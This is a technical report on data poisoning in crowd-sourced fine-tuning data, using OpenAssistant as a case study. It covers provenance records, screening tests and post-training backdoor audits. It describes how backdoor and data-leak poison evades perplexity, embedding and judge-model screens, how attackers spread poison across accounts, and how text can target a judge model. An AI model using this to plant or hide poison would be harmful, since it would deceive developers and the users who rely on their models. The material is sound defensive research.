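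This method will still miss a few dozen changed records in a large file. If the customer cannot trace the data to a copy from before the breach, it may be safer to discard the file and buy new ratings. If the customer has already trained a model on the file, it should go back to an earlier model while it investigates.

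## OpenAssistant and the record kept for each message

After a breach, a customer can trace a suspicious example only if somebody recorded its origin beforehand. Commercial suppliers usually keep such records private. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that collected conversations for training chatbots, published its records with the messages, so anyone can check how much the records would help an investigator.

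### How volunteers built the dataset

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings from a project with more than 13,500 volunteers. Volunteers worked through a website, where they chose a type of task or let the site pick one. They could write an opening prompt, answer as the assistant, continue as the user, label someone else's message or rank several answers to the same prompt.

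OpenAssistant volunteers could contribute one message at a time instead of writing a whole conversation. One volunteer might ask why we can't divide by zero, two others might answer, and a fourth might reply to one of the answers. The messages form a tree that starts with one prompt and branches wherever a message has more than one reply. Volunteers wrote so many opening prompts that the site ran a lottery to decide which to continue. Of the 66,497 trees, 52,159 were single prompts still in the lottery and 10,968 were complete, averaging about eight messages each.

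Other volunteers labelled each message for spam, breaches of the guidelines and quality. The project changed its settings over time, but one published set specifies three reviews per message and automatic deletion of any reply with more than four red flags. Volunteers earned points for their work, and many of the points depended on how other people later judged it.

Moderators also had a private "Trollboard", which ranked accounts by the complaints and negative labels they had received. Moderators could open everything an account had submitted and delete one message or all of them. This helped a few moderators keep up with thousands of volunteers, but it relied on bad messages attracting complaints, and a well-written poisoned example might attract none.

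The project had deleted 3,422 of the 74,781 messages in a sample, or 4.6%. An automated toxicity detector gave the deleted messages an average obscenity score of 1.97%, compared with 0.57% for the others. This is evidence that moderation removed some offensive material, but it doesn't show whether reviewers would have noticed a polite answer with a planted falsehood.

A small number of very active volunteers wrote a significant share of the messages, although the average was about 11 per person. The published settings limit how many unfinished tasks a person can hold at once, but they don't cap the share of messages one person can write. A cap applied to the whole dataset would also miss some concentration within individual languages. English and Spanish account for 71% of the messages, while Slovak has 19, and one person could have written all 19 without coming near a 5% cap.

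### What the published fields reveal

OpenAssistant's dataset card lists the fields stored with each message. The table shows how the main ones could help someone investigating a bad example.

| Field | Question it helps to answer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Message identifier | Which message is this? | Whether anyone edited the text |
| Parent and tree identifiers | Which messages build on it? | Whether the same text appears in other trees |
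| Contributor identifier | What else did this account submit? | Whether one person ran several accounts |
| Creation date | What else arrived at about that time? | When people reviewed it |
| Language | Which language group does it belong to? | Whether the language tag is correct |
| Review count and result | How many people reviewed it, and did it pass? | Who they were |
| Labels | What were its average scores for quality, spam and so on? | How each person voted |
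| Rank | How did it compare with other answers? | Who ranked it |
| Synthetic flag and model name | Did the project record a model as the writer? | Whether a volunteer pasted in a chatbot's answer |
| Deletion flag | Did the project remove it? | Who removed it and why |

If an investigator finds an answer that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, she can list the other messages from the account that wrote it, check what the account submitted that week, and find every reply that builds on the answer. The project also used the links between messages and replies when it deleted a message, because it deleted the replies beneath it too.

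She can't find out who approved the answer. The card's sample message has a quality score of 0.416 from three people. If the site converted its five-point scale to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and averaged the results, the three scores could have been 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5. They could also have been 0, 0.25 and 1, and that wider disagreement would be a much stronger reason to look at the reviewers.

Rankings have the same problem, because the project combined several people's rankings into one order and published only the result. If a volunteer cheated only when ranking, nothing published under their identifier would show it. Kilcher and colleagues trained one model, based on the open model Falcon, only on the top-ranked conversations, so a few rankings could decide whether it learned from a message at all.

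The synthetic flag marks 8,576 messages. The card's sample message has both a model's name and a contributor identifier, so an identifier alone doesn't show that a person wrote the text. The flag depends on contributors being honest. The project banned volunteers for pasting in ChatGPT's answers and searched for phrases such as "as a large language model", but it acknowledged that these checks could not catch everything, and any pasted answers that remain look like human work.

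Many of these fields are optional. According to *oasst data*, the project's notes on its file format, a message needs only an identifier, text, a role and a language, so a file that omits contributors, dates and reviews would still be valid.

### What gets lost in copies

In August 2023 the project exported *OpenAssistant TOP-1 Conversation Threads*, a selection of its best conversations already formatted for training. Another version contains 12,947 conversations and only two columns, text and language. A developer who trains on that version can't see who wrote a message, when, or what reviewers thought of it.

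The developer could recover the missing fields by searching for each message in the original dataset, but only if nobody has changed the text. The original file also stops in April 2023, four months before the export, so the developer might have to search oasst2 too, a later dataset that the project's page, Open Assistant, lists as the final one.

Copies can also acquire wrong information. The project released its data under the Apache 2.0 licence, which requires anyone passing on a copy to include the licence. Baselight's listing of a copied version, *Open Assistant*, gives the licence as CC0, which has no such requirement.

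Merging datasets also makes poisoned examples harder to trace. Kilcher and colleagues trained another Falcon model on a mixture of 88,407 examples, of which 29,899 came from OpenAssistant. The rest came from five other datasets, and the team used only half the examples from two of those. If one of those two later turned out to contain poisoned examples, the team would need a source label on every example and a list of which half it had used.

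In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) checked 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 popular collections to measure how often such information was missing. Licences were missing for 72% of the datasets on GitHub, 70% on the research site Papers with Code and 69% on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets. By reading papers and original project pages, the team reduced the missing share to about 31%.

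The audit also reports that GitHub's licence information was too permissive for 29% of the datasets, Hugging Face's for 27% and Papers with Code's for 16%. These figures include datasets that had no licence on the site but whose creators had restricted their use elsewhere. Fewer datasets had a label that contradicted their creators' terms. On Hugging Face, 122 of the 432 datasets that their creators had limited to non-commercial or academic use were labelled as allowing commercial use. Mahari and colleagues think uploaders often mistook a project's code licence for its data licence.

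The audit lists OpenAssistant twice, as the original and as a version that another project repackaged, each with about 10,000 conversations. A developer who used both without removing duplicates would give the same volunteers' messages, including any poisoned ones, twice the weight.

More recent audits suggest the problem has persisted. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) gathered metadata on 364,917 datasets and about 1.6 million models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.9 million Hugging Face models declared their training datasets. Of the datasets it audited, 2.3% had both the full licence text and the required notices, compared with 74.2% of the software applications.

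Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, followed 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Licences that require people to share adapted versions on the same terms survived to the application in 4.7% of cases, while permissive licences survived in 95.1%. A developer who puts a permissive licence on everything would achieve the same high figure, so it doesn't prove careful record-keeping.

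The 62.3% is a share of chains, not of datasets, and one popular dataset can appear in thousands of these chains. Jewitt and colleagues found that a tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model acquired a licence that its dataset lacked. Correcting the records of a few widely used datasets would therefore help many developers.

People lose licence information even though a licence is a short label with its own place on the page. They probably lose contributor identifiers at least as often, since fewer users ask for them. A wrong licence is not a sign of tampering, however, and none of these audits looked for poisoned examples.

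### A minimum record

A developer needs one record for each source and a shorter one for each example. The table shows both for OpenAssistant, using the sample message from its dataset card. Entries in italics are invented.

| Field | Source record | Example record |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | OpenAssistant's file of all messages, up to 12 April 2023 | Message 218440fd, a reply to message 13592dfb |
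| Contributor pseudonym | More than 13,500 volunteers, with a code for each account | 8e95461f |
| Collection method | Volunteers wrote, labelled and ranked messages on a website | Reply in the role of the assistant |
| Tool or model used | Models wrote 8,576 messages | oasst-sft-0_3000 |
| Transformations | The project merged individual votes into averages and ranks | *Cleaning script 1.4 removed extra spaces on 3 March 2026* |
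| Reviewer | Volunteers and moderators | Three volunteers, who accepted it; identities unknown |
| Hash | *b71e…* | *40d2… before cleaning, 9c5a… after* |
| Permission | Apache 2.0 | Same as source |
| Known incidents | Some volunteers pasted in ChatGPT's answers, and some of these may remain | *None known on 3 March 2026* |

The record should distinguish "none" from "unknown". If the tool field is blank, a reviewer can't tell whether the contributor worked without a chatbot or nobody asked. Mahari and colleagues faced this problem with missing licences, because a blank could mean that the creator had chosen not to attach a licence or that the site had failed to copy it.

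Some examples have more than one origin. The Olmo 3 team, for instance, kept OpenAssistant prompts written by volunteers and had DeepSeek R1 write new answers. The record should give the origins of the prompt and the answer separately, so that a fault in DeepSeek R1 doesn't cast suspicion on the volunteers.

Known incidents belong mainly in the source record, because one incident can affect thousands of examples, and people may discover it years later. After the Mercor breach, for example, a customer could add the exposed dates to one source record and find every affected file. If each example had its own copy of the incident field, the customer would have to update every copy.

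These records need little storage. At 500 bytes each, records for all 3.7 million text examples in the Apertus fine-tuning data would take up less than two gigabytes. Collecting the information is harder, especially from a supplier whose software never saved it. OpenAssistant's developers added outside datasets to their training data, and LAION, the non-profit that hosted the project's code, asked people to describe each dataset and how they had made it, and to include any scripts. That is a sensible way to start a source record, because the person adding a dataset probably knows more about it than anyone who uses it later.

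### Existing formats

Developers can keep source records in an existing format, Croissant, from the industry group MLCommons. It describes a dataset's files and columns in a form that software can read, with fields for the creator, licence and file hashes. An extension covers how people collected and labelled the data. Hugging Face lists Croissant among the tools that work with *openassistant-guanaco*, a subset that timdettmers published of the OpenAssistant data, containing only the highest-rated paths through the conversation trees.

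SPDX and CycloneDX both began as formats for listing software components. The dataset profile in SPDX 3.0 adds fields for how the data was collected and processed, known biases and sensitive personal information, and can link a model to the datasets used to build it. OWASP's CycloneDX can record a dataset's owners, hashes, licence and ancestors, and its entries for software vulnerabilities could reasonably hold known incidents. A company that already uses either format for its software could add training data to the same inventory.

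The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, wrote its standards for businesses that exchange data. The standards cover who issued a dataset, where and when the data originated, how it was generated, what consent exists and what uses the licence allows. A developer could put these questions into a contract with a supplier. The standards are less useful for tracing later changes to a single message.

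All four formats mainly describe whole datasets or files. Croissant, for instance, can label a column as containing contributor identifiers in a form software can read, but it does not require a dataset to have that column. A developer would therefore need to store the example records as extra columns in the data and use one of these formats for the source record.

### Tying a record to a training run

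Even a complete record doesn't prove that a developer trained on the data it describes. At a minimum, the training software should save the dataset's hash, the starting model, the code version, the settings and the order in which it used the examples. If somebody later finds a poisoned example, the developer can look up which models it trained on that example. These logs are enough for a developer that trusts its own engineers, but a customer that pays another company to fine-tune a model may want stronger evidence.

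*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* proposes a way to provide it. Before training, the company hashes each example together with its source, licence and processing history:

leaf = H(prompt, answer, metadata)

H is the hash function. Software pairs these hashes, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any example or its metadata would change the root. To show that one example belongs to a dataset of 200,000, the company needs to reveal only about 18 other hashes.

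The company publishes the root, along with hashes of the starting model and of a manifest that sets out the training rules. At each training step, its software produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets another party confirm that a calculation followed the rules without seeing the private data. The proof covers which examples the step used and how they changed the model. The software then combines these proofs into one.

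The rules can include limits on categories of data, such as medical examples. If c(t) is the number of examples from a category used at step t, and L is the limit for one pass through the data, the proof confirms that

c(1) + c(2) + … + c(T) ≤ L

where T is the number of steps in that pass. The experiments applied such limits to subjects, but a company could in principle treat each contributor as a category and prove that it had respected a contributor cap.

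The main tests used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. With the smaller of two main settings, each proof took 16.8 seconds to produce on a powerful server, and checking the final proof took less than a fifth of a second. A dataset of 200,000 examples in batches of 64 needs 3,125 steps, so producing one proof per step, one after another, would take about 14.6 hours. The larger setting would take about 27 hours. The method also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, by 2 to 3%.

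These figures are hard to check because the paper doesn't name the model it fine-tuned or link to its code. Proofs for a larger model could take far longer. According to the paper, proofs still require a lot of computation when training changes all of a model's parameters or uses long texts.

Another, more basic limit is that the proof, like a valid signature, can't show that the data was clean or the metadata true when the company computed the root. It does prevent the company from showing a customer a clean dataset and training on a different one.

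### Inferring the data from a finished model

Sometimes no record exists, or the developer refuses to share it. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, consider a data owner who suspects that someone has fine-tuned a model on the owner's data without permission. The owner can send the model questions and read its answers, but can't inspect its parameters or the probabilities it assigns to words.

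Researchers have often tackled this problem with membership inference, which uses a model's behavior on a text to infer whether the text was in its training data. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on 7,000 real conversations between doctors and patients, after rewriting them to hide their origin. A lower score on the test should indicate training data. The real conversations scored 0.411, while synthetic conversations that the model had not trained on scored 0.115, so the test wrongly pointed to the synthetic conversations as the training data. The researchers think the synthetic text was easier for the model to predict because its style was simpler.

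Their alternative compares whole collections of text. The auditor first has the model generate many samples, starting from its own output so that the auditor's questions don't influence the result. Software then compares the samples with the owner's data in meaning and word choice, and a statistical test estimates whether the similarity is too great for a model that never used the data.

Huang and colleagues report that this worked better than existing methods on medical and legal data, even when the trainer had paraphrased the data or passed its knowledge through a second model. They argue that a trainer can't remove all traces of the data without losing what made it useful. Words such as "query" and "consult" remained unusually common in the model's answers.

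"ChatDoctor" did too, and it looks more like a chatbot's name than a word doctors use with patients. Part of the fingerprint may therefore come from how someone processed the conversations. That could still identify a particular copy of a dataset, but it would be weaker evidence about who wrote the original.

The method requires a sample of the suspected data for comparison, and it might not reliably distinguish two suppliers whose contractors write in similar ways. It detects the use of a collection, not of individual examples, so it would be of little help in finding 50 poisoned examples among 100,000. In a security review, it is mainly useful for checking a developer's claim that it never used a particular source. A developer investigating its own model would do much better with training logs.

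### False records and exposed contributors

Anyone who can poison a dataset may also be able to falsify its records. Even with hashes and signed manifests, a contributor can pass off a chatbot's answer as their own, sell an account or work under several names, and a supplier can invent reviewers.

It helps to have software record as much as possible when the contributor submits the work. The website can log which account sent a message and when, but it relies on the contributor to report accurately which tools they used. Reviewers can also compare fields. If an account submits a careful 800-word answer 30 seconds after receiving the question, the contributor probably didn't write it in that time, even if they reported that they did.

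A customer can test a supplier's records by choosing examples at random and asking for the original submissions. If 5% of the records are false and the customer can recognise every false one, checking 60 records gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. This would expose a supplier that routinely makes up records, but it would probably miss a single contributor who lied about 50 examples out of 100,000.

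Detailed records also create a privacy risk. Someone who mentions her job in one message, her town in another and an illness in a third may be anonymous in each, but a contributor identifier lets a stranger link the three. OpenAssistant's volunteers knew they were contributing to a public dataset, but they may not have expected anyone to read all their messages as a set. The risk is greatest for people who wrote a lot and for those who wrote in languages with few contributors.

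A message can still pose a risk after it is deleted from a dataset. OpenAssistant published a separate file of messages that it had deleted or that had failed review. The file is useful for studying what moderators caught, but some of the messages may contain personal information that a reviewer wanted to keep out of the dataset, since that was one of the problems volunteers could flag.

Random codes with a separately stored key can protect contributors as well as chatbot users. Hashed email addresses are not a safe substitute, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them and look for matches. Giving each customer a different set of codes would stop two customers from combining their records. Dates in public copies usually need to be precise only to the month, and the supplier can keep the exact times for investigations.

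Hashes of short examples carry a similar risk, because someone who guesses the text can confirm that it is in the dataset. Adding a long random value to each example before hashing prevents this, provided the supplier keeps that value private.

The publisher of a public dataset could also keep the contributor codes private and look up examples on request. A developer would send the identifiers of several bad examples, and the publisher would reply with a list of other examples from the same accounts, without naming anyone. This would work only while somebody maintained the service, which is a lot to ask of volunteers after a project like OpenAssistant has finished.

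## Screening tests on crowd-sourced data

Screening is meant to find bad examples among thousands or millions of others before training starts, while provenance records help an investigator who has already found one. Random spot checks rarely find poisoned examples when there are few of them, so developers also use software that scores every example and flags the most suspicious.

Each screen relies on an assumption about how poisoned examples differ from clean ones, for instance that they are repetitive or strangely worded. If the assumption is wrong, the screen can do worse than picking examples at random.

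### How the screens work

The simplest screens look for repetition. Software puts every example into lower case, removes extra spaces and hashes the result, so that copies get the same hash. To find near-copies, it splits each example into overlapping runs of, say, five words and compares two examples at a time:

similarity = runs found in both examples ÷ runs found in either

Pattern checks search for things such as web addresses, invisible characters or words that are oddly common. Draganov and colleagues built a check of this kind by comparing a new dataset with a trusted one:

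word score = count in the new dataset ÷ count in the trusted dataset

The test divides by counts from the trusted dataset, with the minimum count set to one to avoid dividing by zero. Such tests take little compute, but they miss a poisoned example that uses ordinary words and appears only once.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × the sum of log p(token))

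where p(token) is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. A screen usually flags the highest scores, on the assumption that an attacker's text will read strangely. Slang, dialect and rare names also score highly.

Other screens compare examples by meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If a and b are two such lists,

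similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

A developer can give each example an outlier score of one minus its average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours. In a dataset of mathematics problems, a cake recipe would get a high score and a poisoned mathematics problem would not. Fifty poisoned examples that closely resemble one another would also get low scores, because they are each other's neighbours.

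Spectral signatures are designed to find groups like that. The developer trains a model on the suspect data and records the model's internal numbers for each example, h. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) gives the score of an example as

s = (h − average h) · v

where v is the direction in which the examples vary most. A trigger gives the poisoned examples a feature in common, and this can pull v towards them. The developer then removes the examples with the largest scores, ignoring plus and minus signs.

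The method did well on images at first. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) used a dataset with 5,000 images of each type of object, where 250 poisoned images could make a model misclassify more than 90% of images containing the trigger. The screen removed many of the poisoned images, and often all of them. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tried the method on a less visible attack, with 100 poisoned images among 800. The screen was given the poisoned category and could flag 135 images, but in most tests it found none of the poisoned ones because they were too similar to the clean ones.

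The method also compares examples that share a label, as *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes for programming data. Conversations have no such labels, so a developer would have to group them by task or source.

A developer can also ask a language model to decide whether to keep each example, using written criteria. In one version, Draganov and colleagues had the model first read 1,000 examples to identify suspicious themes, then remove every example that matched one. A model can recognise harmful meaning that word counts miss. But an attacker can write text addressed to the model, so its instructions should tell it to treat each example only as material to assess.

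To see how the data changes a model's behaviour, a developer can train one small model on the whole dataset and another without a particular source:

effect of the source = test score with it − test score without it

Two runs on identical data can give different scores, so the developer should repeat each run. With 30 sources and three repeats, this takes 93 training runs. The comparison reveals only behaviour that the developer thinks to test, and a small model may fail to learn a backdoor that the full-sized one would learn.

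### A screening test on mathematics problems

In September 2026, Furukawa and Oprea tested whether screening would catch the ordinary-looking examples they had used to make a model leak other contributors' data. An attacker can collect the leaked data from the model's written answers alone.

The test used 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean ones from OpenMathInstruct, a public set of mathematics problems. Three anomaly detectors screened the mixture. CVDD learns what normal text looks like and scores how far each example departs from it, DATE trains a model on small tasks made from the text itself, and SIK looks for outliers among embeddings. Each detector examined the instructions alone, the responses alone and the two together, and flagged the most unusual 2%. A language model also judged each complete example.

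Precision is the share of flagged examples that are really poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the screen flags. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect screen would score 1.

| Screen | Text examined | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | Instruction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CVDD | Response | 0.369 | 0.388 | 0.378 |
| CVDD | Both | 0.136 | 0.143 | 0.139 |
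| DATE | Instruction | 0.020 | 0.400 | 0.038 |
| DATE | Response | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DATE | Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SIK | Instruction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SIK | Response | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| SIK | Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model judge | Both | 0.017 | 0.041 | 0.024 |

Five of the ten tests found no poisoned examples. The best result, from CVDD on responses, is consistent with about 38 poisoned examples among the 103 flagged. The judge's figures are consistent with about four among 235, which is slightly worse than picking examples at random, since nearly 2% of all the examples were poisoned.

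DATE's 40% recall on instructions overstates its performance. Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicate text before running the detectors. Their poisoned set covered five topics with 20 examples each, and the examples on a topic apparently shared one instruction. If so, only five poisoned instructions were left to find, and DATE flagged two of them along with about 100 clean ones.

Removing the duplicates may also have removed the best clue. A simple count of repeated instructions would have shown that five appeared 20 times each. Repetition is only a modest warning sign, because developers sometimes repeat prompts on purpose, as the Olmo 3 team did, and an attacker could avoid it by rewording each instruction. Still, a developer should count duplicates and record who submitted them before deleting any.

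Screening for unusual examples worked poorly because the poisoned examples were well written, on topic and free of harmful content, and the researchers took the questions in them from the same dataset as the clean examples. The judge checked whether each example suited the task, answered the request, was safe, respected privacy and didn't tamper with safeguards. A poisoned example can meet all five criteria and still do harm, because the private data it causes to leak is in other people's examples.

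The experiment helped the attacker by supplying questions from the target dataset, which a real contributor would have to imitate. It also helped the defender by using a 2% cutoff that matched the true share of poisoned data, which a real developer wouldn't know.

Even the best screen would probably not have stopped the leak. It would have left about 60 poisoned examples, and in the 14-billion-parameter model Furukawa and Oprea tested, 50 caused as much leakage as 100. Having the model learn only from the responses, not the instructions, worked better. The share of training questions the researchers could recover almost word for word fell from 6.48% to 1.70% in one poisoned model and from 6.07% to 0.77% in another. Poisoning still increased some other measures of leakage.

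Comparing training runs might also reveal the poison, depending on the dataset. On OpenMathInstruct, a model with 7 billion parameters leaked 1.84% of the questions without the poison and 6.48% with it, a difference a developer would notice if it tested for leaks. On a second dataset, the same model leaked 1.19% without the poison and 1.28% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The usual performance tests would help little, because most of those scores barely changed.

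### Poison that is less surprising than clean text

Perplexity did just as badly in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, October 2026), which tested it on poisoned data that a dishonest supplier might offer to developers who want higher benchmark scores. The researchers used GPT-2, an older language model, to score equal numbers of clean and poisoned inputs, and set the cutoff so that the screen flagged at most 5% of the clean ones.

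| Data | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | Poisoned inputs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 24.65 | 20.70 | 2.8% |
| Tweets | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0% |
| Harmless requests that models may wrongly refuse | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0% |

The screen did worse than random selection, since flagging 5% of the inputs at random would have found about 5% of the poison. GPT-2 predicted the poisoned inputs better than the clean ones. Ordinary tweets contain slang and abbreviations, which probably explains part of the large gap on the tweet data.

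Wu and colleagues acknowledge that flagging the least surprising inputs might work better. A randomly chosen poisoned input had a lower score than a randomly chosen clean one about 90% of the time for the tweets, but only 59% of the time for the exam questions. A developer wouldn't know beforehand which end of the scale to search, and searching both would produce more false positives.

They also ranked examples by how badly a partly trained model predicted the responses. The poisoned examples again scored lower, apparently because the model had already learned the planted behaviour. In the 2023 instruction-tuning experiments, filtering by a similar ranking had removed half of the wrongly labelled poison, so poisoned examples can score either high or low on this screen too.

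### Where screens work

Screens work much better when the poison contains something visibly odd. Before testing their own attack, Draganov and colleagues tried their screens on attacks from earlier research. In the first test below, the screens had no information about the attack. In the others, the judge had a full description of it, and the word-frequency check could compare the data with a clean version of the dataset.

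| Poison | Word-frequency check: caught / false positives | Judge: caught / false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor triggered by a strange word | 100% / 0% | 100% / 6% |
| Facts that make a model adopt a dictator's persona | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0.07% |
| Text about dishes from one country | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Answers in a hidden code | Not tested | 100% / 0% |

Some of the judge's 6% false positives were harmful examples that didn't contain the strange word, so a developer might have wanted to remove them anyway. The perfect scores in the last three rows are less encouraging because a developer rarely has a description of the attack. Both screens passed the fairest test, the strange word.

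A full description didn't help the judge against the poison that Draganov and colleagues made themselves. That poison survived every defence they applied to the data.

An attacker with little skill or patience might reuse a published attack without changes, which simple screens have a good chance of catching. A more careful attacker can run the same public screening tools on the poisoned examples before submitting them. A clean result is therefore good evidence that the data contains no crude poison, but only weak evidence that it contains no carefully made poison.

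### Five thousand flags for forty bad examples

Even a screen that catches most poisoned examples can produce an unmanageable number of false alarms. If 50 examples in a dataset of 100,000 are poisoned, a screen that catches 80% of them with a false-positive rate of 5% will flag 40 poisoned examples and about 5,000 clean ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged examples are then poisoned.

In general, if t is the share of the dataset that is poisoned, q the share of poison the screen catches and f its false-positive rate, then

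share of flags that are real = qt ÷ (qt + f(1 − t))

Here only 0.8% of flags, or one in 126, are correct. That is 16 times the rate of one in 2,000 that a reviewer would find by reading at random, but reading all the flagged examples would still take 14 hours at ten seconds each. A tired reviewer who has seen a hundred false alarms in a row may also miss a correct flag.

Lowering the false-positive rate would help more than catching the remaining poisoned examples. If the screen caught all 50 poisoned examples, one in 101 flagged examples would be poisoned. If it still caught only 40 but wrongly flagged 0.5% of the clean examples, about one in 13 would be.

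Another option is to flag an example only when two screens agree. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 examples, 50 of them poisoned. If each screen catches 80% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones, and their mistakes are independent, both will flag about 282 examples, 32 of them poisoned. Real screens often make the same mistakes, though. For instance, perplexity and embedding distance may both flag a harmless poem in a rare dialect.

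A developer with plenty of data could also delete all 5,040 flagged examples without reading them, which would leave ten poisoned examples. According to the rough formula from the 2025 fine-tuning experiments, attack success would fall from about 85% to 7%. But if the screen caught only 39% of the poison, as CVDD did in its best test, about 31 poisoned examples would remain and the attack would still succeed about 77% of the time.

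Removing the flagged examples also skews the remaining data, because the clean ones among them aren't a random 5%. They may include much of the data in small languages, informal English or unusual subjects. The developer should check what it would lose and keep the removed examples in quarantine in case it needs them later.

### Screening contributors as well as examples

Flags are more informative if the developer groups them by contributor, which requires a contributor identifier on each example. In the earlier case, one person wrote 2,000 of the 100,000 examples, including all 50 poisoned ones. An honest contributor with 2,000 examples would have about 100 flags. The attacker would have about 138, with 40 on poisoned examples and 98 false alarms.

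A developer can check whether such a difference is likely to be chance. If a contributor wrote n examples and F of them have flags, then

z = (F − fn) ÷ √(n × f × (1 − f))

For honest contributors, z should usually lie between −2 and 2, which means between about 80 and 120 flags for someone who wrote 2,000 examples. The attacker has 138 flags and a z of 3.9. A reviewer could read those 138 examples in 23 minutes, and nearly one in three would be poisoned.

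Grouping flags by source works less well when the source is large. If the attacker's examples arrived in a supplier's delivery of 20,000, the delivery would have about 1,038 flags instead of the expected 1,000, an unremarkable z of only 1.2. The developer therefore has to group the flags by individual contractor.

Even a weak screen can be useful if the developer counts its flags by contributor. In the mathematics test, CVDD flagged about 1.3% of the clean responses and 39% of the poisoned ones. If one person had submitted all the poison along with 100 ordinary examples, CVDD would have flagged about 39 of that person's examples, compared with two or three for an honest contributor. Furukawa and Oprea didn't test this, but their figures suggest that a developer could have found the contributor even though the screen missed most of the poison.

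Grouping doesn't make every screen effective. The judge in the same test flagged about 4.6% of the clean examples and 4.1% of the poisoned ones, so the attacker would have looked slightly more honest than average. The same would happen with the perplexity screen in the benchmark study. A developer should therefore compare each contributor's whole range of scores with other people's and investigate differences in either direction. An account whose tweets have a median perplexity of 59, when the median elsewhere is 233, is worth investigating even though none of its tweets seems strange.

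An attacker can respond by spreading the poison over many accounts. With one poisoned example in each of 50 accounts, no account would stand out. A contributor cap makes hiding the poison harder. With a cap of 20 examples, an attacker who uses only three accounts has to fill them almost entirely with poison, and each would have about 14 flags instead of one. To avoid this, the attacker would need dozens of accounts that pass the identity check.

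A volunteer who writes in Slovak or specialises in chemistry may get far more flags than average for harmless reasons, so the fair comparison is with people doing similar work in the same language. A high count is a reason to quarantine someone's examples and read some of them, but it isn't proof of an attack, because more than 200 of 10,000 honest contributors would have a z-score above 2 by chance.

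### Audits after training

Some poisoned examples will get past every check on the data, so a developer also needs to audit the trained model for planted behaviour. An audit at this stage has the advantage that the poison has already taken effect. It also avoids some of the difficulty of screening a large dataset, because it requires one verdict on the model instead of 100,000 verdicts on examples.

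*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that examines the dataset, then queries the model's original and fine-tuned versions. It detected about half of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 1%. A company that fine-tunes 100 harmless models would expect one false alarm, which its staff could easily investigate, but an attacker would still have about an even chance of going undetected.

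*ToxScreen* tests whether an auditor can find a backdoor's trigger without the training data or a clean model for comparison. The auditor can inspect the model's internals and knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering dangerous requests. The benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

The simplest method was the most successful. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added the real trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts. They ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 test cases and in the top three in 17. Three other, more sophisticated methods used the model's internal calculations to search for a trigger. They never found the real one, but found text that made the model misbehave for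 other reasons.

This result is promising, but the test conditions made the trigger easier to find. The researchers put the real trigger on the list and inserted each candidate in the position used during training. An auditor might have neither advantage. A list of single tokens could also miss a trigger made of several words or one that depends on the subject of a conversation. The search is also large, at around 3.6 million prompts per model. A developer who still has the training data could probably make a shorter and better list from words that are unusually common in one contributor's examples.

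A high score doesn't prove that somebody planted a trigger either. In one test, 97% of random candidates made a 4-billion-parameter model label dangerous messages as safe, so the real trigger's top ranking meant very little. But *ToxScreen* reasonably argues that a model so easily misled is suspicious in itself, and a developer has good reason not to release it.

Some poisoned data contains no trigger for a screening test to find. *PoisonForge* (2026) describes attacks that make a model insert content chosen by the attacker whenever it does a particular task, such as writing verse, while it behaves normally on other tasks. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, developed an audit for this kind of attack. The auditor needs copies of the model from before and after fine-tuning, but doesn't need the fine-tuning data.

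The audit starts with a list of 141 tasks and finds the three on which the two models differ most. Both models read the same text, and at each position the software compares the probabilities they give to possible next tokens. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities and m is their average, the difference is

D = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Harmless fine-tuning also produces differences, so a high D only tells the auditor where to look.

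The auditor then collects 90 responses from each model on each of the three tasks. Software searches for words or phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's responses and never appear in the original model's. If one appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses, the auditor reports that model as poisoned.

Sun and colleagues tested 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The audit reported the right task for 56 of them. Many of the others had barely learned the planted behaviour. The audit reported the right task for 45 of the 53 models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of responses. It also flagged one model in a separate set of 30 clean ones, because fine-tuning had made that model often use the phrase "make sure".

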